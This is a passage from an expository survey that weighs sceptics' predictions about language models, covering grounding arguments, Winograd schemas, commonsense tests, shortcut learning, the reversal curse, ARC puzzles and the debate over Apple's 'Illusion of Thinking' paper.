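An **agent** is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and reading the results. The nonprofit METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people. GPT-5's time horizon at a 50% success rate was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. An agent writes many thousands of tokens during such a task, so if each token carried a 1% chance of a fatal error, it would almost never finish.

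The pattern of failures also counts against the formula. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers run each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, about 3% of the tasks would have given the same result all six times. GPT-5's success therefore depended much more on the task than on chance errors in individual tokens.

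Long tasks are still harder for agents than short ones, and LeCun was right to worry about early mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely notice or reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated world where they have to survive and build, reports that most of them eventually recover when the system displays an error message, but that they leave out details they read earlier when there is no sign of a problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes evidence that failures cluster at particular stages of a task, which is inconsistent with the assumption of a constant error rate.

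The deciding factor in all these cases is whether the agent can find out that it has gone wrong. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also suggests this. METR had added much longer tasks and some that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on judgement than on coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

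## Predictions drawn from learning language without grounding

Unlike the critics in the previous section, who focused on what training rewards, others object to what a model learns from. They say that a model trained only on text can't learn what words are about. Several of them named questions they said such a model would get wrong, so there are dated predictions to check.

### The Chinese–Chinese dictionary

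In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up a symbol leads only to more symbols. Harnad called this the **symbol-grounding problem**. He thought some symbols must connect to things outside language, for example through perception. Researchers call such a connection **grounding**.

Not every word needs its own direct connection to what it refers to. In Harnad's example, someone who has never seen a zebra can learn the word from the description "a horse with stripes" if they can already recognise horses and stripes.

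Harnad's problem is about where meaning comes from. Like the Chinese Room, it gives no reason to expect bad answers from a system without grounding, unless good answers require grounding. Thirty years later, two linguists argued that some good answers do require it.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, even in principle. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They used **form** for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They defined **meaning** as a relation,

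M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. M contains the pair (e, i) if a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i, and understanding e means working out i. If somebody in a stuffy room says "It's warm in here", the intent may be to get a window opened, and that concerns a window, not a word.

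Training text contains expressions but not the intents behind them. According to Bender and Koller, a model that sees only the expressions can't learn how they relate to the intents, much as nobody could learn the numbers in a phone book from a list of the names.

They illustrated this with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and can eventually predict how B will reply to A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

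O passes for B in small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how well it works. O doesn't know what a coconut is, but it has seen B respond to similar news with something like "Cool idea! Great job!", and the same reply satisfies A. Bender and Koller say that A reads meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O can't help, because that would require connecting the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

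Bender and Koller tried the plea on GPT-2, one of the leading language models of the time. In her lecture *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, Bender (2023) shows two of its replies: "The bear is chasing me!" and "You're not going to get away with this!"

An appendix to the 2020 paper contains a more precise prediction. Bender and Koller had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", and it did badly. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model, including GPT-2, because the answer depends on arithmetic, which is outside the text.

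This prediction failed almost at once. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in May 2020, a few weeks before the conference where the paper appeared. Given some worked examples, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in a test and about 80% of the three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of the four-digit ones. It was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense, with no post-training, so its success is a clear counterexample. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, adds that researchers have since taught addition to much smaller transformers.

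Current chatbots also handle the bear example easily. They tell A not to run, and suggest how to look large and how to use the sticks.

Bender and Koller said explicitly that the amount of text made no difference. Defenders of their argument can point out that a chatbot has read many pages about bears, whereas the octopus, O, had only two people's messages, but that defence departs from the original argument. Bender and Koller argued that because people always have something new to say, O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies if it had no access to meaning. This would make O like Block's conversational machine. O might instead find a compact procedure, as a network does when it learns to add.

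The phone book comparison shows where the argument is weakest. A list of names contains almost no information about the numbers, but what people write depends heavily on what the world is like, so a learner can get a good deal of information about the world even from unlabeled text.

Guerzhoy compares O with early astronomers, who could watch the sky but not touch it. Many theories fitted their observations, and a preference for simple ones helped them choose. O could do the same with theories about the islands. It might notice that the frequency of some words varies with the tides, which it can feel. The analogy shows that O could learn about the world this way, but not that it is likely to. The network trained on planetary orbits, described in the previous section, predicted the planets' positions very well without finding Newton's law.

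Bender has kept to the original conclusion. In her 2023 lecture she asked whether the audience could learn Thai if they had unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, with all pictures and all text in other languages removed. She argued that the only strategies that work bring in outside information, such as recognising the translation of a book you already know. She may be right about learning what Thai words refer to, but a language model trained in that library could probably continue a Thai sentence, whether or not that counts as learning Thai.

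A text-only system would still fail one part of the catapult task. A asked B to build the catapult and report how it went. A chatbot has no coconuts, so it could only make up a report, however well it understood the word "coconut".

### What "stochastic parrot" claims

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the source of the phrase "stochastic parrot", is mostly about the environmental impact of ever larger language models, the biases in their training data and the harm that fluent synthetic text could do. In its best-known passage, Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text "is not grounded in communicative intent", nor in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. They described such a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how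 the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

In May 2026 Bender wrote in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* that the phrase is a description, not an empirical hypothesis. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, also published a clarification in 2026, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. The 2021 paper had applied the phrase to language models rather than to AI in general, and it defined language models as systems trained to predict strings of text. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) argues that the term was coined for models fresh from pre-training, and that these behave nothing like the chatbots people use now.

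If "stochastic parrot" is only a description, it can't support a forecast, because it fits a model that passes its next exam as well as one that fails. Yet people often use it to make forecasts. They say that a chatbot is just a stochastic parrot, and so will never be any good at law or medicine, without giving a reason why a system that fits the description would fail at either.

The 2021 paper made one general claim about ability, that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". But it gave no independent way to tell which tasks those are, so whenever a model succeeds at a task, one can conclude that manipulating form was enough. Bender and Koller's claim a year earlier was easier to refute because they named a specific task, arithmetic.

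"Any model of the world" is also ambiguous. If it means that nothing inside the network represents the situation the text is about, a counterexample is the Othello model, which kept track of the board. The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026) instead reads it as saying that a model's text reflects how people talk about the world. On this reading, even a live train timetable reaches the model only as more text. No experiment could refute this reading, but it doesn't imply that the model will get the train times wrong. Salvaggio finds the claim about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, because developers use human ratings to fit a model's text to an imagined reader.

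Bender has objected to treating the paper as a set of forecasts. Her 2023 lecture includes the question of how she felt now that her predictions had come true, and her answer, "Those weren't predictions, they were warnings!" But she ends the lecture by concluding that language models are almost never useful in high-stakes settings, because checking their output takes too much time and expertise. That conclusion depends on how often a model is wrong and how long its output takes to check. Both are measurable and can change even if the description of the model stays the same.

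### The Winograd schemas

Other critics offered test questions. The best known are **Winograd schemas**, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 and developed with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They are named after Terry Winograd, the creator of SHRDLU. In a typical example, the test-taker reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and has to say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

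The two sentences differ by one word, so a program that knows only which words often appear with "trophy" and "suitcase" should get about half of them right. Levesque and his colleagues expected a machine to need to know about objects and containers to answer well, and they thought anything that did would very probably be doing what we call thinking in people.

In a 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge competition, the best program scored 58%. By 2019, language models with some extra training on similar problems were scoring over 90%, and in 2020 GPT-3 scored about 88% without that training. Davis (2022) writes in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* that he was by then "confident that GPT-3 would do well" on such questions. He and Gary Marcus later helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history of the test.

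Davis concluded that the schemas had been a poorer test of common sense than he and his colleagues had hoped, not that the models had common sense. That is a legitimate response, but it means giving up the premise that linked success on the schemas to common sense, which three experts had thought about carefully. They had tried to pick a task that statistics about text could not solve, and in less than a decade the models' results showed that they had picked the wrong one.

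### Cranberry juice and fried eggs

In early 2020, Marcus published prompts that GPT-2 completed absurdly, and he argued that more data would not fix the problem. GPT-3 was a good test of this claim because it was a much larger model of the same kind. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a forum post from 2020, reports that GPT-3 handled the same examples well in a conversation that began by telling it that it was the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers correctly even when the questions are silly. According to the wiki page *GPT-3*, the blogger Scott Alexander later tried nine of the prompts on an improved version of the model and counted five to seven right answers, depending on how strict one was.

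*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists the results of 157 tests from August 2020, which used harder questions. In the most famous one, you have poured a little grape juice into your cranberry juice, you can't smell it because you have a cold, and you are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story by having you drink it, and added, "You are now dead."

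Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 was not a reliable interpreter of the world, and they were right about the GPT-3 of 2020. But their tests don't measure how often it failed, because, as they acknowledge, the questions were neither representative nor systematic. They designed the questions to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly.

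Two years later, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) tested 80 of the examples on a newer version and reported "some improvement". The new model was much less likely to give ridiculous answers or wander off the subject, and its mistakes were subtler. This counts against the view that the errors come from a lack of understanding that no amount of text can supply, because the new model still learned from text. The improvement is what one would expect if functional understanding comes in degrees.

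Hofstadter, whose chess forecast had failed, described in The Economist in June 2022 some nonsensical questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered that they usually have toast and fruit. When asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about.

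People had known about this behaviour since 2020. An online discussion, *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, quotes GPT-3's answers that a foot has two eyes and a blade of grass has one. Gwern (2020), in *GPT-3*, had also pointed out a remedy, which was to include an instruction in the prompt not to answer nonsense questions. Within days of Hofstadter's article, a forum post called *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* reported that GPT-3 rejected his questions when prompted to say "yo be real" to anything absurd.

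GPT-3 answered absurd questions because of its pre-training. In most lists of questions and answers, a question is followed by an answer, not a complaint about the question, so a model that continues such a list will usually supply an answer. GPT-3 could often distinguish absurd questions from sensible ones, but it hadn't been trained to be helpful or honest. Gwern drew the general lesson that prompting can prove that a model has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it.

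Critics can fairly answer that an ability isn't worth much if nobody can rely on it without the right prompt, and that warning the model about nonsense gives it a large hint. The answers Hofstadter got from GPT-3 showed that people couldn't trust it as it stood, but not that its successors would be equally clueless. Ordinary chatbots now point out that fried eggs don't eat. In a 2023 interview, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs about AI were collapsing.

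### An object on a table, and a stubborn man

LeCun made the boldest of these predictions on a podcast in January 2022, when he said that a machine trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He said he believed that no text in the world explains this, so not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it. GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this in March 2023.

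People often write about the rule's consequences, though LeCun may have been right that few write down the rule itself. For example, a waiter wheels in a trolley and somebody takes a cup from it, or a removal man shifts a desk and the lamp falls off. A model can predict such stories better if it has learned the rule behind them.

That doesn't mean text contains everything. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that language models scored below people on EWoK, a 2025 test of basic physical and social knowledge. LeCun's general suspicion that text is a poor source of physical knowledge was more defensible than his claim that models would never learn one particular fact from it.

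Noam Chomsky has doubted since the 1950s that statistics about strings of words could explain language. His example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although hardly anyone would ever have said it. The simple statistical models of the time could not tell an unlikely sentence from an ungrammatical one. In March 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote about ChatGPT in The New York Times. They suggested that a program might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that John is so stubborn that nobody can talk to him. By analogy with "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", the program might take it to mean that John won't talk to other people. GPT-4, which OpenAI released six days later, interprets the sentence correctly.

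Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that it is a mistake to infer that a system trained on strings can only learn facts about strings. They point out that people learn to speak from sounds but know more about language than how it sounds.

Researchers have studied how neural networks learn to form questions. To turn "The boy who can swim will win" into a question, English speakers move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, producing "Will the boy who can swim win?" A cruder rule would move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, producing "Can the boy who swim will win?" In 2018, researchers found that some networks learned the cruder rule. Later networks, trained on the same data with a different and more realistic objective, learned the correct one. They still saw only text, so the earlier failure came from how the networks were trained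 rather than from a lack of grounding.

In one recent test, sceptics asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the action of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the sceptics had intended and added a caveat about how the verb might work. Futrell and Mahowald don't recommend judging models by single prompts, and they accept that models' grasp of sentence structure can still differ from ours.

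### When the answers are in the training data

Sceptics have a good reply to much of this, which is that the training data may be contaminated. Once a critic publishes a question, copies and discussions of it spread over the web, and the next model trains on them. The developer might even have added the right answer by hand.

The economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. It answered that there was nothing to worry about, and contradicted itself when he asked three more times. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a blog post, reports that after he published the question, GPT-3 gave the same sensible answer every time. This gave Smith grounds to suspect that OpenAI had fixed that particular answer. But by then OpenAI had also begun to train its models on the preferences of human raters, which improved answers to questions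 that no critic had asked, so one improved answer isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

A fresh variant that needs the same knowledge can test whether an answer was put in by hand. Alexander tried one for each of the prompts he borrowed from Marcus and found no sign that OpenAI had done this. For the prompt about the bear, one could ask about an angry swan and a deckchair.

Researchers can also search the training data. OpenAI looked for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in its GPT-3 test and found only 17 of them, so memorised sums can't explain a score of 80%. The Winograd schemas had leaked much more. A check for overlapping text flagged 45% of them. If GPT-3 had memorised all of those and guessed the rest, it would have scored

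0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 ≈ 73%.

It actually scored about 88%, and only slightly less on the schemas that the check hadn't flagged.

Altering a familiar test sometimes shows that the sceptic is right. In a standard test of whether children can follow someone else's beliefs, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard. Somebody moves it to a green one while he is out, and the child has to say where Maxi will look. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes altered versions in which Maxi has no false belief, for instance because the cupboard doors are transparent. Some models still answered as if they had been given the original story. They had learned something about the test as well as about beliefs, so their scores on the original version overstated their ability.

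Contamination is therefore a reason to distrust particular scores, but the predictions about arithmetic and the moved table were still wrong. The predictions were that a model trained on text would never learn the underlying facts, and models now apply those facts to sums and objects that nobody had listed in advance.

### Can text supply meaning?

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the definition of meaning that started the argument. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen a prime number, and people learn what "quark" or "justice" means mainly by learning how it connects with other ideas. Text is full of such connections. In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025) argues that most words can be defined through others, though a few must get their meaning from somewhere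 else, as a mathematician must start from axioms. Harnad made a similar point about zebras. The disagreement is over whether a system without the few grounded words has any meaning at all.

Another defence is that words must refer to things, but each speaker doesn't need contact with those things. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy because they belong to a community that has a history of using the name. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a language model's words may refer to things through the same community's history of use. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

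Part of this dispute is about the word "meaning", but part is about structure that researchers can look for. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that have never seen a colour but arrange colour words much as human colour vision arranges colours. In another experiment, researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" or "north", in a small world written out as text. It could then use direction words that weren't in the examples, even after the researchers rotated the whole world. It failed when they scrambled the directions so that they were no longer consistent with one another. GPT-3 was therefore relying on how directions relate to one another, which it had learned from text.

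If models fail because they lack grounding, training them on pictures should help, especially with things that text describes badly. So far, pictures have helped less than this view predicts. The same book reports that models trained on both images and text had trouble in 2023 with relations as simple as "left of" and "under", and that a large study in 2026 found that many of these faults remained. Either the failures had another cause, or pictures are the wrong kind of grounding.

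Bender would probably choose the second explanation. Her lecture cites evidence that babies don't learn a language from television or radio alone, and that they learn words faster when they and a parent are paying attention to the same thing. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, has used the lives of blind and deafblind people such as Helen Keller to argue that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts. Bender and Katz (2026) object that the comparison dehumanises disabled people and doesn't show that a language model is like a person. Keller's case shows that a person can form concepts without sight and hearing, but it doesn't show that text is enough, because she could touch things and deal with other people.

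Agents get some of the interaction these critics ask for. When an agent deletes a file and then can't open it, it gets feedback from the world about the words "delete" and "file". But this feedback arrives mostly as text, and it changes the model's weights only if developers later train on it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, nobody has yet tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the meanings of words.

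## Brittleness and poor generalisation

Some sceptics made a more careful prediction than "a machine will never do this". They said a system that matches surface patterns will do well on familiar questions but fail when someone changes a detail that doesn't affect the answer. Researchers call this **brittleness**. Examples include the superhuman Go program that couldn't cope with a loop of stones and the models that misread the chocolate story when the cupboard doors were transparent.

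The forecast that AI will be brittle and generalise poorly has held up better than any other forecast drawn from its lack of understanding. It concerns functional understanding, so researchers can test it, and they have often found the failures it predicts. But a shortage of relevant examples in the training data could also explain many of these failures. If that is the full explanation, the failures should disappear once developers add such examples.

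### Who paid whom?

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a **shortcut** as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in more challenging conditions. It suggests that shortcuts may be common to all learners, including animals and students.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined one shortcut in detail. In the task they studied, a program reads two sentences and determines whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by using a cruder rule and answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second.

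Changing the first sentence to "The actor was paid by the judge" shows which method is being used. The sentence no longer implies that the actor paid the judge, but it contains all of those words, so the crude rule still gives the answer "yes".

Training on MNLI, the standard training set for this task, encourages a program to learn the crude rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples in it that fit the rule and 261 that break it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the exceptions have a word such as "not" in only the first sentence, and a program can handle those with another shortcut.

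The researchers wrote 30,000 new sentence pairs, half of which break the crude rule or a narrower version of it. They tested four programs that had done well on ordinary questions. On the pairs that break the rule, most of the programs' scores were below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, a leading language model at the time, got 0% on pairs that swap the two people, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the whole test.

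BERT probably had the information it needed for this task but hadn't learned to use it, although its failure looks like a plain lack of understanding. Earlier research suggested that it could distinguish subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in the test to the training data, making it about 8% larger, BERT did very well. The improvement carried over only partly to types of sentence they had left out of the extra training.

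Programs trained on MNLI alone still use the shortcut. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its baseline models answered yes for 94.7% of the pairs, although yes was correct for only half.

Current LLMs can use shortcuts too. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the questions, which makes many of them difficult or impossible for people to answer. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on MNLI fell from about 89% to about 68%. Guessing would get 33%, so the model kept 63% of its advantage over chance. It kept only 29% on ANLI, whose questions people wrote specifically to fool models. The other models that answered directly showed the same contrast between the two tests.

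This happens because MNLI's wording reveals many of the answers. For example, a "not" in the second sentence often means that the two sentences contradict each other. The researchers found the same effect in 368 new questions that no model could have seen, so memorisation alone doesn't explain it.

However, this doesn't show that models ignore the nouns when a question includes them. A person forced to answer a damaged question would also use whatever clues were left. Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares of its advantage on the two tests (43% and 38%), though the researchers tried it on only 400 questions from each.

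### "Jump twice"

If you know what "twice" means and somebody teaches you a new verb, "to dax", you immediately understand "dax twice". The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks only associate things with one another, and so can't explain this ability to combine familiar parts in new ways.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the claim on networks that predate transformers. They used 20,910 commands, such as "jump around left twice", which a network had to turn into a series of actions. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining 20% right.

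The networks did much worse when the researchers held back a whole type of command from training. The best network trained only on shorter action sequences got 20.8% of the longer ones right. In another experiment, the training data included "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The best network got 1.2% of the combinations with "jump" right.

Lake and Baroni then added a few combinations with "jump" to the training data. With 8 added, the score on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3%, and with 32, to 88.4%. A person would presumably need none, so the sceptics were right that these networks learned differently from people, but the networks could learn the combinations. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) added in *Jump to better conclusions* that the test didn't always measure the kind of generalisation it was designed for.

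Later models have overcome these failures. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a version of GPT-3 14 worked examples that showed how to break a command into parts, and the model got at least 99% of the commands right, including the long ones. In 2023 Lake and Baroni themselves trained a transformer on many small tasks in which the meanings of words changed, and it learned to combine new words about as well as people do.

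A more recent experiment shows how much the variety of training text matters. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models on descriptions of made-up families. They then told each model that one new person was another's father and had it complete a sentence saying who was whose son. Models that had read one description of each family were right 13.5% of the time, compared with 95% for models that had read ten differently worded descriptions of each.

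### Tom Cruise's mother

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-3 could rarely recall newly learned facts in the reverse order, which surprised many researchers. They trained the model further on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". It was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, as in the training text, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description.

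"The Reversal Curse" reports that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, could name the child only 33% of the time. It could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

If a prompt contains the fact in one direction, GPT-4 can easily state it in the other, which suggests that the model does understand what "mother" means. Its failure to get from the name of Tom Cruise's mother to his comes from how training stores facts. Most web pages that mention her are about him, so the model gets little practice in going in that direction.

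The gap between forward and reverse recall is now much smaller, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) report in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the others. Many of these facts probably appear on the web in both directions, though, so this is a weaker test than one with invented facts.

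Researchers disagree about whether the reversal curse is built into language models. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, calls it fundamental. But in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a small model's score on reversed facts from almost zero to 50% by changing its training data. Zhu and colleagues attribute the curse to generating text from left to right, because a model that doesn't work in that order didn't have the problem.

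The sceptics can point to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), which examined the internals of models that other training methods had apparently taught to infer "B is A" from "A is B". These models seemed to store the two statements as separate entries, so they could answer questions in both directions without having learned that the statements express the same fact.

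### Oliver's kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a well-known collection of word problems for schoolchildren, into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Models' scores varied across the sets of versions, even though the steps needed to solve each problem stayed the same. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Most models also did better on the original problems than on the new versions, possibly because they had seen the originals in training. For GPT-4o the difference was negligible.

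The researchers then added a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Details like this reduced scores in every model tested, by over 65% in the worst case. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs can't reason logically and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data.

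*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines the effect of changing the names and numbers in problems and finds it clearly in only 8 of 20 models. Part of the effect came from larger numbers in the new versions, which can cause arithmetic errors even when a model can work out how to solve the problem. However, *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that all the newer models it tested did worse on altered problems.

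The criticism doesn't apply to the kiwi problem, which is better evidence of brittleness. But Mirzadeh and colleagues offer a likely explanation, which is that the training data didn't cover such cases because its problems contained only the information needed to solve them. A model trained on such problems learns that every number matters. Children learn this too. When researchers in a 1979 French experiment told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, most of them calculated an answer.

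Poor coverage can't fully explain these failures, though, if it means only a lack of examples to follow. The researchers showed models eight solved versions of the same problem before giving them the version with the irrelevant detail, and most still did badly. Testing a current chatbot on the Oliver problem would tell us little, because it has been online since 2024.

### Puzzles designed to be new

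In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test meant to make memorised knowledge useless. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a test of it should use tasks that nobody could have practised.

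For five years, results on the test supported the sceptics. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles, and in 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5%. Then, in December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with much more computation. OpenAI had trained the model on some of the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were different.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle, while the best models scored a few per cent. Less than a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85%.

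The third version, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People could finish all the games, but the leading models scored below 1% at launch. The scoring penalises wasted moves, so a model that scored near zero may still have completed some levels. Even so, models that could solve most of the earlier puzzles were very poor at exploring an unfamiliar world. But models did about as badly on the previous version when it was new, so a low score at launch is a poor guide to how long the weakness will last.

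A high score can also mislead. In a 2025 study, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues gave models simpler puzzles of the same kind and asked them to produce the grid and state the rule. When the puzzles were in text, the best models produced grids about as accurately as people, but their rules relied on accidental features of the examples more often than people's did. With pictures, the models produced far fewer correct grids, although many of their stated rules were right. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the text puzzles and understated their grasp of the visual ones.

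Mitchell argues for better tests in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She sets out six principles and recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, which can't explain their answers either. One of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst changed the conditions, as McCoy and colleagues did with the judge and the actor, and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for small movements that people made when he reached the right number. More questions of the usual kind would not have revealed this, because Hans would have kept getting them right.

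### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most widely discussed paper on the limits of reasoning models is *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers. It used four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

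Ordinary models did as well as models trained to reason in writing, or better, on easy puzzles, but worse on harder ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, followed within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it with the AI model Claude Opus. He later said that it had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious.

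One was about length. A tower of *n* disks takes at least

2^n − 1 moves,

which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. The models had to list every move. If each move takes about seven tokens and the limit is 64,000, no model can write out the solution for more than 13 disks, however well it understands the puzzle. Lawsen reported that models could write a short program that solved the puzzle for 15.

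The other objection was that the river puzzles have no solution when there are six or more pairs of people and the boat holds three. The Apple researchers had counted these puzzles as failures by the models.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated the experiments a month later. When given only solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models easily handled more than 100 pairs. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. Solving eight disks takes only 255 moves, so the limit on output length can't explain the difficulty.

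Small errors may explain some of the collapse at ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi. By LeCun's formula, a model with a 0.1% chance of error on each move completes the 255 moves for eight disks about 77% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks about 36% of the time. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues built a system to catch such errors, which used a separate call to a small model for each move and took a vote among several answers. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The researchers had supplied the procedure, so the result doesn't show that the model could have found it, but a collapse at ten disks clearly can't be used to predict what the same kind of model can do inside a better system.

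### Correct definitions, wrong examples

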